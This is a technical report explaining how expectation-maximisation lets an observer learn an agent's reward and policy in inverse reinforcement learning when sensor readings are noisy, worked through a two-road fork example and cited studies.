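# Learning an Agent's Policy from Noisy Observations: Expectation-Maximisation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

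## What does the observer see, and what does it want to learn?

Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent might be a taxi driver, a worker sorting fruit or a robot. The observer is usually a program that has to predict the agent's behaviour or take over its task. It looks for a reward, which assigns a number to each situation and action. An agent trying to collect as much of this reward as possible should behave roughly as the observed one did. Most methods assume that the observer has recorded every state the agent passed through and every action it took. Real sensors seldom provide such a record, since trees hide the agent, positioning signals drift and microphones pick up half a word. The observer then has to work out what its readings mean while it is still learning how the agent behaves. Expectation-maximisation,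 a general statistical procedure for data with hidden parts, is one way to do both together.

Economists have worked on much the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, mostly to predict how people would respond to a new tax or rule. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

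### The agent's problem and the observer's

A Markov decision process is the standard description of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and transition probabilities T(s′|s,a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The agent's policy, P(a|s), is its rule for acting: the probability of each action in each state. When the agent follows its policy it leaves behind a trajectory X = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and the probability of that trajectory is a product of the agent's choices and the world's responses:

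P(X) = P(s₀) · Πₜ P(aₜ|sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that explains an agent's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for the policy with the highest expected total. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment. In the modern version, which Arora and Doshi state in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the observer knows every part of the Markov decision process except the reward and must find the reward that best explains a set of trajectories. (Like most of the field, they call the agent the "expert" and the observer the "learner".) They also assume that the observer sees all the trajectories perfectly.

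### Why look for the reward as well as the policy

An observer that only wanted to copy the agent could record which action the agent took in each state, without learning the reward. But that record has no entry for states the agent never visited. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has learned to turn right at one intersection and then reaches another that was not on the demonstrator's route. A reward that depends on general features, such as distance or traffic, can still be used to rank the options there.

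An agent with a different body can also use the learned reward. A robot arm and a human hand have different actions available, so the human's policy may be useless to the arm, but the arm can use the human's reward to solve its own decision problem. As Arora and Doshi point out, even a small change in how reliably actions succeed can spoil a learned policy while leaving the reward unchanged. *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to the field, quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

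There is a catch, which is that behaviour does not single out one reward. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and build a new reward

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[h(s′)|s,a] − h(s)

Both r and r′ lead to the same policy, so an observer cannot tell them apart from trajectories in one environment, however many it sees. If the transition probabilities change, however, the two rewards can lead to different policies. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the observer sets r̂(s,a) = log P(a|s). This "reward" reproduces the behaviour exactly under the softmax model described below, but it is only the policy in another form, and there is no reason to expect it to transfer to a new environment any better than the policy does. The transferability that Ng and Russell praised is a property of the true reward, which an observer can approximate only with further assumptions, for instance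 that the reward depends on a few features chosen in advance, or that the reward of one action in each state is already known.

### Fitting a reward when everything is visible

The observer usually assumes that the reward is linear. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) is based on this assumption. The observer picks features φ₁, …, φ_K, each a number attached to a state-action pair (miles of motorway, say, or left turns), and supposes that the reward is their weighted sum, θ₁φ₁ + … + θ_Kφ_K. It then has to learn the weights θ. A policy's feature expectations are the average totals of each feature along its trajectories. Because the reward is linear, a policy's expected reward is the weighted sum of its feature expectations. So if the observer finds a policy with the same feature expectations as the agent's, that policy has the same expected reward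 whatever the true weights are, provided that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

The rest of this report uses a fork in a road as its example, because it is about the smallest one with all the parts of the problem. In each episode, the agent arrives at the fork, goes left with probability p or right with probability 1 − p, and the episode ends. The agent gets reward θ for going left and 0 for going right. The example needs only one feature, which is 1 for left and 0 for right, so its expectation is p.

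At the fork, matching the feature expectation determines the whole policy. With a third road straight ahead, also with reward 0, it no longer does. If the agent goes left 60 percent of the time, the remaining 40 percent can be split between the other two roads in any proportion. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing, from all the distributions over trajectories that match the feature expectations, the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(X) log P(X). Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice requires the fewest assumptions beyond the feature expectations. It gives the two remaining roads 20 percent each.

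The same rule yields a formula for any number of trajectories. Attach one multiplier θₖ to each feature constraint and another, η, to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to P(X) to zero gives −log P(X) − 1 + Σₖ θₖφₖ(X) + η = 0, where φₖ(X) is the total of feature k along X. Hence

P(X) = exp( Σₖ θₖφₖ(X) ) / Z(θ)

with Z(θ) as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the log-linear model, so named because the logarithm of the probability is linear in the features. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e. In this form the model holds when transitions are deterministic, meaning that each action leads to one certain next state.

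At the fork, the left and right trajectories have weights e^θ and 1, so the probability of turning left is p = e^θ/(1 + e^θ), which gives θ = log(p/(1 − p)). An observer who watched 100 episodes with perfect sight and counted 60 left turns would estimate p = 0.6 and θ = log 1.5, about 0.41. With more features there is no such formula, and the observer maximises the likelihood of the trajectories by gradient ascent. The gradient is the feature totals in the data minus the totals the current model predicts. When transitions are deterministic, every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum.

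Fixing the reward for right at 0 is harmless here, because a single choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that the equivalent assumption is "far from innocuous" in problems with several steps. If it is wrong, the fitted model can match the behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what happens in a changed environment.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a road network with over 300,000 segments. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's real one for 78.8 percent of the distance, compared with 72.4 percent for the route with the shortest expected travel time. The best rival method, which also learned drivers' preferences, reached 77.7 percent, so most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning preferences.

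Researchers who know the true reward, as in a simulation, often score a method by its inverse learning error. This is the value lost, under the true reward, by following the learned policy instead of the agent's optimal one. The error can be zero even when the estimated reward is far from the true one. Suppose the true θ at the fork is 1, and the observer takes whichever road is better under the reward it has learned. With an estimate of 0.1 or 5, it always goes left and the error is zero, though the two estimates predict very different behaviour for the agent. With an estimate of −0.1, it goes right and the error is 1.

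### When actions have uncertain results

The log-linear formula needs more care when transitions involve chance, as they do in most applications. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiplied each trajectory's weight by the probability of its transitions, assuming that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. When the effect is large, the model predicts too much risk-taking. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 3 or −3 with equal probability. The safe option has weight e¹ ≈ 2.7 and the gamble has weight ½e³ + ½e⁻³ ≈ 10.1, so the model predicts that the agent gambles 79 percent of the time, even though the gamble's average reward is 0. The formula weights the gamble as if the agent could choose the lucky outcome. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as risk-seeking behaviour that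 the model implies by mistake.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired it by changing which entropy to maximise. An agent does not know how a gamble will turn out when it decides whether to take it, so future states must have no influence on earlier actions. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in each action given the state the agent has already reached, E[−Σₜ γᵗ log P(aₜ|sₜ)], and leaves out the randomness of the world. Maximising it under the same feature constraints gives a policy that the observer can compute by working backwards from the last step:

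Q(s,a) = Σₖ θₖφₖ(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)|s,a]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

P(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. At the last step, Q is just the immediate reward. Ordinary value iteration, the textbook method for solving a Markov decision process, has the same structure but sets V(s) to the largest Q(s,a). Soft value iteration replaces this maximum with a smooth approximation, which is why it is called soft and the resulting policy is called a softmax policy. For the gamble, Q is 1 for the safe option and 0 for the risky one, so the predicted chance of gambling drops to 27 percent.

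The smooth maximum also takes into account how many good routes lie beyond each choice. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, where one splits off at the first junction and the other two share a road before they part. A model that applies the softmax formula to ordinary optimal values gives the first route probability ½ and the others ¼ each, merely because of where the junctions lie. In soft value iteration, the shared road is worth log 2 more because two good routes lie beyond it, so each route gets ⅓. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, soft value iteration and the log-linear formula always give the same route probabilities. The fork involves a single step and no chance, so both give p = e^θ/(1 + e^θ).

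In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best policy generally picks one action in each state, so a policy that randomises needs explaining. Gleave and Toyer treat the randomness as room for mistakes, which humans make often. Economists instead assume that the agent does not randomise, but chooses the best action given passing influences on its preferences that the observer never sees. If these influences are independent from step to step and follow a certain bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the observer's predicted probabilities are given by exactly the same softmax formula. On this reading, the observer sees less than the agent even in the "fully observed" problem, but the hidden influences are simple enough for the formula to account for them.

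### Readings in place of states

Ziebart and colleagues had only sparse satellite positions for the taxis, so they first fitted these to the road map with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about a vehicle's position and reweights them as signals arrive. They also dropped roughly 30 percent of the trips for being too short, too circular or too noisy. They then learned the reward from the cleaned routes, as if they had observed those routes directly.

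The alternative is to model the sensor. An observation model, P(ω|X), gives the probability of each reading ω for each thing X the agent might have done. Bogert, Gui and Doshi (2022), in *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, illustrate it with speech, where X is the words, ω is the sounds in a recording, and the same word sounds different in different accents. They treat the observation model as fixed and separate from the agent's reward, although the sensor's errors may depend on where the agent goes.

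The fork also has a sensor, which reports "left" with probability 0.8 when the agent goes left and 0.3 when the agent goes right. The observer knows both probabilities but never learns which reports were correct. Over 100 episodes it receives 70 reports of "left" and 30 of "right", and it has to estimate p and θ from these.

Noise of this kind differs from occlusion, where the observer sees some states or actions perfectly and the rest not at all. Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016) studied occlusion in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, splitting each trajectory X into a visible part Y and a hidden part Z. In one of their problems, a drone tracks a fugitive across a grid partly covered by forest. In another, a robot arm learns to sort balls from recordings of people doing it. The cameras capture where each hand and ball goes but not how hard the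 hand grips, which matters because soft balls need a gentle grip. Under occlusion, the observer can trust what it sees, and the gaps can be informative as well. If the drone has lost the fugitive, the fugitive is under trees. Similarly, if a hedge hid the right-hand road at the fork and the sensor had no other fault, every blank would mean "right". With the noisy sensor, no reading is this certain, because either report could follow either turn.

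The same notation covers occlusion as the special case in which the reading is simply Y. However, the 2016 method requires perfect knowledge of everything it does not treat as hidden, so it cannot use noisy observations. For the noisy case, Bogert and colleagues used the example of a fugitive with a hidden radio tracker. The tower that receives the tracker's signal becomes less accurate with distance and sometimes misses a signal, especially from behind a mountain range.

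So far the agent has known its own state exactly, but an agent may also see only part of its state. The literature describes this in nearly the same words as an observer's partial view of the agent. The "partial observations" in the title of the 2022 paper are the observer's. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), a "partially observed" Markov decision process is one whose state the agent cannot see. Such an agent acts on a belief, which gives a probability for each state it might be in, and its policy maps beliefs to actions.

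The two situations call for different solutions. If the observer's view is poor, the agent's behaviour still reflects its reward as usual, and the observer has to reconstruct that behaviour. If the agent's view is poor, even a perfect recording of its behaviour can mislead. A driver who turns into a closed road may not know it is closed, and an observer who overlooks this will infer that the driver prefers closed roads. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, list the two situations separately and write that the choice of a learning method has to take such cases into account. In their example of a limited observer, a robot watches a person walk around an obstacle that the robot's sensors miss, then copies the detour when no obstacle is there. Until the discussion of wrong models, we assume that the agent sees its own state and only the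 observer's view is limited.

### Hidden Markov models and expectation-maximisation

The fork is the case of a single step. When the agent takes several steps, the readings form a sequence, and the standard tool for such sequences is the hidden Markov model. In this model, each hidden state depends only on the one before, and each reading depends only on the hidden state at that moment. Apart from the starting state, the model is defined by the probabilities of moving between hidden states and the probabilities of each reading in each state. Given these, a forward and a backward pass through the sequence yield the probability of every hidden state at every moment. Bogert and colleagues point out that a noisily observed agent is a special hidden Markov model, in which the probability of moving from s to s′ is Σₐ P(a|s)·T(s′|s,a). The two passes therefore require the agent's policy, P(a|s),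 which the observer doesn't know.

Expectation-maximisation, or EM, fits a model's parameters when some of the data it describes is hidden. If the observer knew the trajectories, it could find θ by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and if it knew θ, it could use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each trajectory given the readings. EM starts from a guess at θ and alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current θ to compute P(X|ω), the probability of each hidden trajectory given what the sensor reported. The M-step refits θ as though the observer had seen all of these trajectories, each weighted by its probability. When both steps are exact, no round makes the actual readings less probable under the model. The procedure stops once θ stops changing, possibly at a local maximum that is not the global one. At the fork, the E-step computes only two probabilities, that the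 agent went left given a report of "left" and that it went left given a report of "right". The M-step then sets θ = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the average of those probabilities over the 100 reports.

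## Why is the agent's policy unavailable until learning ends?

An observer that sees everything computes the agent's feature expectations once, by averaging over the recorded trajectories. These expectations stay fixed while it searches for the θ that reproduces them. An observer with noisy readings has no recorded trajectories to average over, so it has to work out the feature expectations from the readings. To do that, it needs the policy it is still trying to learn.

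### The policy on both sides of the equation

Write P̃(ω) for the fraction of readings that equal ω. For each feature k, the observer wants a model P(X) that satisfies

Σ_X P(X)·φₖ(X) = Σ_ω P̃(ω) · Σ_X P(X|ω)·φₖ(X)

The left side is the feature expectation under the model. On the right, the observer takes each reading, considers every trajectory that could have produced it, and averages their feature totals, weighting each trajectory by its probability given the reading. Those probabilities come from Bayes' rule:

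P(X|ω) = P(ω|X)·P(X) / Σ_X′ P(ω|X′)·P(X′)

So P(X), the thing to be learned, is on the right side as well. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, write out the factors for a sensor that gives one reading ωₜ per step:

P(X|ω) ∝ P(s₀) · Πₜ P(ωₜ|sₜ,aₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) · P(aₜ|sₜ)

The observer knows the starting probabilities, the sensor and the transitions, but not the last factor, the policy. In the paper's application, a robot hides from a patrolling robot and listens to it move. Loudness falls with the square of the distance, so the patroller sounds equally loud at any two spots the same distance from the microphone. Knowing where it tends to go helps tell those spots apart.

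Bogert and Doshi (2021), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, faced the same problem with a robot that learns to sort onions by watching a worker. They write that computing the trajectory probabilities requires the worker's policy, but "we will not have the correct policy ahead of time". Bogert and colleagues stated this more strongly in 2022, writing that the policy is "only available after our EM-based algorithm is complete".

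### One report, several meanings

The fork shows how much can depend on the missing factor. Its sensor reports "left" with probability 0.8 after a left turn and 0.3 after a right turn, so

P(left | "left") = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.3(1 − p))

| Agent's probability of going left, p | Expected share of "left" reports | Probability of a left turn after "left" | Probability of a left turn after "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
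| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.727 | 0.222 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.914 | 0.533 |

If the agent goes left 80 percent of the time, even a report of "right" probably follows a left turn. If it goes left only 20 percent of the time, most reports of "left" are false.

The policy matters less when the readings are better. Suppose the sensor gave five independent reports per episode and all five were "left". The probability of a left turn would be 0.993 with p = 0.5 and 0.998 with p = 0.8, so the observer could almost ignore the difference. Bogert and Doshi point out that a video camera can produce hundreds of readings a second, though neighbouring frames are hardly independent. When someone walks in front of the camera, there may be no readings, and the observer must rely on only the transitions and the policy.

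An observer can also avoid the difficulty by assuming a policy at the start. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, study agents that choose their movements so that someone watching can infer, say, their goal. The watcher in their model presumes a reward, solves the agent's decision problem for it, and takes the resulting softmax policy, P₀(a|s), to be the agent's. What remains is a filtering problem, which means estimating the current state from the readings so far. After each new reading ω, the watcher updates its belief B(s), the probability it gives to each state:

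B′(s′) ∝ Σ_a P(ω|a,s′) · Σ_s T(s′|s,a) · P₀(a|s) · B(s)

The watcher knows every term on the right-hand side, so one pass through the readings is enough. But the readings never change P₀. At the fork, a watcher who presumes p = 0.5 assigns probability 0.727 to a left turn after every report of "left". That probability is the same for the first such report and the last, even though 70 of the 100 reports were "left" and the watcher expected 55.

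### Not yet computable, or not determined?

In their 2022 remark, Bogert and colleagues are explaining why the observer cannot compute the trajectory probabilities at the outset. The problem is the order of the calculations, and alternating between the two can deal with it. They are not claiming that noisy readings contain too little information to determine the policy, which no algorithm could fix.

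At the fork the observer can get around the circle altogether. For any p, the sensor reports "left" with probability 0.3 + 0.5p, so the probability of a particular sequence of 70 "left" and 30 "right" reports is

(0.3 + 0.5p)⁷⁰ · (0.7 − 0.5p)³⁰

This is largest when 0.3 + 0.5p = 0.7, which gives p = 0.80 and θ = log 4 ≈ 1.39. The observer has estimated the policy without deciding what any single report meant.

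The same approach works for longer trajectories, at least in principle. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, take a candidate reward, solve the agent's decision problem to get a policy, and then compute the exact likelihood of the readings by summing P(ω|X)·P(X) over all plausible trajectories. This avoids circularity because each candidate reward comes with its own policy. However, the sum can have an enormous number of terms, and each new candidate requires solving another decision problem. They therefore also developed two approximations based on simulated trajectories, and showed that approximate inference could estimate the parameters of a model of human behaviour from task completion times alone. The circularity therefore comes from trying to match feature expectations that the observer cannot measure directly, and an observer with unlimited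 computing power could avoid it.

More computation would not help if the sensor were broken. Suppose the sensor at the fork reports "left" 70 percent of the time whichever way the agent goes. Seventy reports of "left" are then equally probable under every p, so Bayes' rule returns the p that the observer put in. An iterative algorithm that starts at 0.9 stops at 0.9, and the same is true of any other starting value. The algorithm finishes and produces a policy, but that policy is the observer's first guess.

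The rewards r and r′ of the previous section, which lead to the same policy, have the same problem. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, stresses that the problem comes from the model, not from a particular estimator. It also arises for any two policies that give the readings the same distribution.

Sometimes the ambiguity matters little. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) deals with data that record who was acting and the situation before and after each step, but not the action. Its method aims to recover each demonstrator's policy, but at best up to a relabelling of the actions, since nothing in the data determines which action is number 1. With the broken sensor, by contrast, the observer learns nothing about the agent's preferences.

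Most cases lie between a good sensor and a broken one. Bogert and Kothe (2023), in *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, generated random problems in which a hidden variable with ten possible values produces noisy signals. Their method chooses the highest-entropy distribution that fits both the signals and the assumed features. They measured its error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. Even with the exact probability of every signal, equivalent to infinite data, only about 57 percent of runs were essentially perfect (a divergence of at most 10⁻⁷). Some of the other runs may have failed because the solver missed the best solution. But most solutions had high error when there were fewer than six distinct signals, and adding a second sensor reduced the error sharply, as one would expect if information was missing.

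### Decoding each reading separately

Converting the readings into trajectories before applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can distort the estimates. The simplest version takes each report at face value. At the fork, the observer then counts 70 left turns and concludes that p = 0.70 and θ = 0.85, whereas maximising the likelihood gives p = 0.80 and θ = 1.39.

This mistake is hard to notice with only 100 reports, because the standard error of the likelihood estimate is about 0.09 and the reports are only 1.8 times as probable under p = 0.80 as under p = 0.70. With 10,000 reports in the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.009 and the reports are more than 10²⁴ times as probable under p = 0.80, but the face-value estimate is still 0.70. As the number of reports grows, the face-value estimate converges to 0.3 + 0.5p, which equals p only if p = 0.6.

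Bogert and Kothe explain the failure by noting that the decoded distribution need not reproduce the signals the observer received. For example, an agent with p = 0.70 would produce "left" reports 65 percent of the time, not 70. A distribution that does not reproduce the signals cannot be the true one, so its feature expectations can be right only by chance.

An observer who always picks the most likely explanation of each report will get the policy wrong, even with the true policy as its prior. With p = 0.8, a left turn is the more likely explanation of both reports, so the observer records 100 left turns and concludes that p = 1. Every time the sensor reports "right", the observer treats a left turn as certain when its probability is only 0.533.

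Decoding each reading separately causes another problem in longer trajectories, because the decoded path can jump between places that the agent could not have travelled between in one step. Shahryari and Doshi use such a method as their baseline. At each step, it picks the state and action that make the current reading most probable, ignoring both the transitions and the policy. It is faster than their own algorithm. In the fugitive-tracking problem, this kind of decoding places the fugitive at the same safe house every time the tower misses a signal, although the fugitive is not heading there.

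### Dropping the gaps

The observer could instead throw away the steps at which the sensor recorded nothing. Suppose a different sensor at the fork never confuses the two roads but misses half of the right turns. If the agent goes left 80 times and right 20 times, the sensor records 80 left turns, 10 right turns and 10 blanks. If the observer throws away the blanks, it estimates p as 80/90, or 0.89, and watching for longer does not change the estimate.

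If the sensor missed half of all turns in each direction, the observer would have 40 left turns and 10 right turns and would get the correct value, 0.80. Dropping the gaps is safe at the fork only when the chance of a gap does not depend on what the agent did. Real sensors often don't meet this condition. The radio tower in the fugitive problem misses more signals from behind the mountains, so discarding the misses makes the fugitive seem to avoid that area.

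Occlusion is the extreme case. Bogert and Doshi point out that an average over the visible steps leaves out the hidden states. If a drone can never see into the forest, "time spent in the forest" averages zero in its data, however strongly the fugitive prefers to be there.

### Computing the state probabilities only once

A more careful observer keeps the probabilities, but computes them once, from a guessed policy. At the fork, with p = 0.5 as the guess, the estimated share of left turns is

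0.7 × 0.727 + 0.3 × 0.222 = 0.576

This is further from 0.80 than the face-value estimate was, because the guess has pulled the answer towards itself.

The observer may also get the guess from a trained classifier without realising it. Bogert (2022), in *Notes on Generalizing the Maximum Entropy Principle to Uncertain Data*, considers an observer that uses such a classifier, for example a neural network that labels images. The classifier's probabilities partly reflect the mix of examples in its training set, which engineers often balance on purpose. If they trained one on equal numbers of left and right turns at the fork, it would ideally return 0.727 and 0.222 for the two kinds of reading, and averaging its outputs would give 0.576 however many images the observer collected. The observer could correct this by dividing out the training mix and multiplying in the true one, but the true mix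 depends on the policy, which the observer is still trying to learn.

Bogert and colleagues find a fault of this kind in the earliest work on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning from noisy observations, *Activity Forecasting* (Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues, 2012), which used outdoor surveillance video to predict where pedestrians would walk. They object that it did not use the learned model to improve the state distribution, which could lead to incorrect results. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski similarly describe the method as estimating from the observations how often the agent visits each state, using this to estimate the feature expectations, and then applying standard methods.

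The original paper supports the main criticism, although it does not quite match either description. During training, Kitani and colleagues compare the features that the current policy predicts with an average over demonstrated trajectories, and they never recompute this average as the policy improves. However, training has no separate step that turns readings into state probabilities. The pedestrian tracker's output is an extra feature, whose weight falls during training if the tracker is imprecise. How much the missing feedback matters depends on where the demonstrated trajectories come from. The paper describes its test trajectories as annotated. If people also annotated the training trajectories, there was little noise to correct, but if those trajectories came straight from a tracker, its errors would affect the learned reward.

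Kitani and colleagues use the learned policy to interpret noisy readings, but only at test time, with the weights held constant. When they fixed the start and goal of each walk, the average distance between the estimated and true paths fell from 52.1 to 1.4 pixels for one tracker and from 19.9 to 5.3 for another. They did not then learn again from the tracks the policy had cleaned up.

### What happens with unlimited data

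The constraint at the start of this section passes a test that the shortcuts fail. As readings accumulate, the observed fractions P̃(ω) approach the true probabilities P(ω). Putting these and Bayes' rule into the right side gives

Σ_ω P(ω) · Σ_X [P(ω|X)·P(X) / P(ω)] · φₖ(X)

= Σ_X P(X)·φₖ(X) · Σ_ω P(ω|X)

= Σ_X P(X)·φₖ(X)

P(ω) cancels in the first step, and the last sum over ω equals one because the sensor always gives some reading, even if blank. The result is the left side of the constraint, so the true distribution satisfies that constraint. Bogert and colleagues give this proof and show that trajectories decoded by picking the most likely explanation do not generally have this property.

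The proof shows that the truth is a solution, but not that it is the only one. At the fork, p = 0.80 satisfies the constraint, but so do p = 0 and p = 1. An observer who is certain that the agent always goes left, for example, will explain every report as a left turn. Any finite θ rules out both extremes, but with the broken sensor, every p satisfies the constraint.

Bogert and colleagues tested their method against most-likely decoding on many randomly generated maximum entropy problems, with random sizes and random sensors. For each problem, they generated a set of readings and gave it to their own method. For the comparison, they converted each reading to its most likely cause and fitted an ordinary maximum entropy model to the result. They then measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each learned model and the true one, with 1,100 runs for each plotted point. Their method kept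 improving as the number of readings grew, until it matched a control that used the exact probabilities P(ω). Most-likely decoding levelled off at a higher error.

The decoding alone accounts for the gap, because these problems contained no agent, transitions or policy, and the learner knew the sensor's error rates exactly. Bogert and Kothe found the same weakness in their later tests. Most-likely decoding did as well as every other method when each signal identified its cause with certainty, but it fell far behind all of them when the signals were noisy, even with as many distinct signals as causes and the exact signal probabilities.

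## How does expectation-maximisation learn the policy and the reward together?

At the fork, an observer who guessed p = 0.5 and computed the probability of each turn once got an estimate of 0.576, which is closer to 0.80 than the guess but still far off. If the observer puts 0.576 back into Bayes' rule and averages again, the estimate rises to 0.632, and further rounds bring it to 0.80. Expectation-maximisation repeats these two steps. In a problem with many states, the observer estimates only the reward weights θ and computes the policy from them by soft value iteration, so every update of the reward also updates the policy.

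### From a missing label to a missing trajectory

Statisticians had worked with constraints that have P(X) on both sides before anyone applied them to observing an agent. Wang, Schuurmans and Zhao (2012), in *The Latent Maximum Entropy Principle*, illustrate such a constraint with people's heights. If we know only the mean and mean square of a population's heights, the distribution with the highest entropy is a single bell curve. Suppose the histogram has two peaks because the sample mixes men and women. A statistician who knew which group each person belonged to could match the mean and mean square within each group and get two bell curves, but without those labels, the statistician can't compute the group averages.

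Their solution is to fill in each missing label with its probability under the model. Write Y for the part of the data that the statistician sees (the height) and Z for the hidden part (the label). The latent maximum entropy principle chooses the distribution with the highest entropy that satisfies

Σ_X P(X)·φₖ(X) = Σ_Y P̃(Y) · Σ_Z P(Z|Y)·φₖ(Y,Z)

P(Z|Y) depends on the model, so this problem is circular in the same way as the observer's. Wang and colleagues solve it by alternating between filling in the labels and refitting the model. For the heights, this is the standard EM algorithm for a mixture of bell curves.

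In 2016, Bogert and colleagues used the missing part of a trajectory, instead of the label, as the hidden variable Z. In their ball-sorting problem, Z is the firmness of each grip. The cameras miss this but record how long each movement takes. Gentle grips are slightly slower on average than firm ones, though the two ranges overlap. Bogert and colleagues therefore made the duration of the last action part of the state, in twelve steps from under 0.3 to over 1.3 seconds. A slow grab then makes a gentle grip more likely, and the method combines this evidence with its current estimate of the worker's preferences to infer the firmness.

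The 2016 method still required the observer to see Y perfectly. Shahryari and Doshi made the whole trajectory hidden and let each reading depend on the agent's action as well as its state. Dependence on the action was hard to handle with a microphone, because one loudness value indicates how far away the patrolling robot is but not whether it is approaching or moving away. The observer needs two values in a row to infer the action, but then each reading depends on more than one time step. They solved this by treating loudness as a curve within each step. For a robot moving at constant speed, the curve has the form k/(at² + bt + c). The observer fits this curve to whatever samples arrive and uses the fitted parameters as the reading for that step.

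### Keeping the sensor out of the model

Shahryari and Doshi maximised the joint entropy of readings and trajectories, using a log-linear form for the joint distribution P(ω,X). In 2022, Bogert and colleagues objected that this is hard to interpret because the log-linear distribution is P(ω,X) rather than P(X). Their principle, uncertain maximum entropy, maximises the entropy of P(X) alone, subject to the constraint of the previous section. They leave out the readings because these are part of how the observer gathers data, not part of the agent.

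The fork shows what could go wrong if the observer instead maximised the joint entropy of the turn and the report. This is the entropy of the turn plus the average entropy of the report given the turn. The report's entropy is 0.500 after a left turn and 0.611 after a right turn. With the sensor's error rates held fixed and no other constraint, the maximum is at p = 0.472, so the agent seems to slightly prefer the right-hand road only because the sensor is less reliable there. Adding the constraint p = 0.80 gives a weight of θ = 1.50 instead of 1.39, and a new sensor would change it again.

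Shahryari and Doshi's algorithm avoids this error through an inconsistency. Their features depend only on the trajectory, so their log-linear formula gives every reading the same probability whatever the agent did. This contradicts the observation model used elsewhere in the algorithm. But the inconsistency only multiplies the normalising constant by the number of possible readings, which doesn't change the best θ. Both methods therefore update θ in the same way, and the 2022 objection concerns the derivation more than the numerical results.

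Uncertain maximum entropy includes ordinary and latent maximum entropy as special cases. Its constraint becomes the ordinary one, with counted features, when every reading identifies its trajectory, and the latent one when every reading identifies Y and carries no information about Z. Bogert and Kothe later limited the second case to searches that start from the uniform distribution. The 2022 paper also combined the principle with maximum causal entropy so that the method can handle actions with uncertain results.

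### The term that the derivation drops

With fully visible trajectories, the log-linear formula follows exactly from maximising entropy. With noisy readings it does not. The derivative of the Lagrangian (the entropy plus the constraints, each times its multiplier) with respect to P(X) is now

−log P(X) − 1 + η + Σₖ θₖφₖ(X) − D(X)

where

D(X) = Σₖ θₖ · Σ_ω P̃(ω) · [P(ω|X)/P(ω)] · ( φₖ(X) − E[φₖ|ω] )

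and E[φₖ|ω] is the average total of feature k over the trajectories that could have produced ω, weighted by their probabilities. The terms before D are the same as in the visible case. D appears because a change in P(X) also changes how the observer interprets each reading, and with it the right side of the constraint. Since P(ω) and E[φₖ|ω] both contain P(X), setting the whole derivative to zero gives no formula for P(X).

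Wang and colleagues drop D and set the rest to zero, which restores P(X) = exp(Σₖ θₖφₖ(X))/Z(θ). The methods of 2016, 2017 and 2022 all do the same. (The version of D in Bogert's notes omits the effect of P(X) on the other trajectories that could explain a reading. This does no harm, as the notes then drop the whole term.)

Bogert points out that D is zero when every reading identifies its trajectory. Otherwise it can be large. At the fork, with p = 0.80, the full derivative is zero when log(p/(1 − p)) = 0.19·θ, which gives θ = 7.28. Without D, θ is 1.39. The policy is the same either way, because the constraint alone fixes p. But a multiplier of 7.28 is not a reward in the sense used so far, where an extra unit multiplies a trajectory's probability by e.

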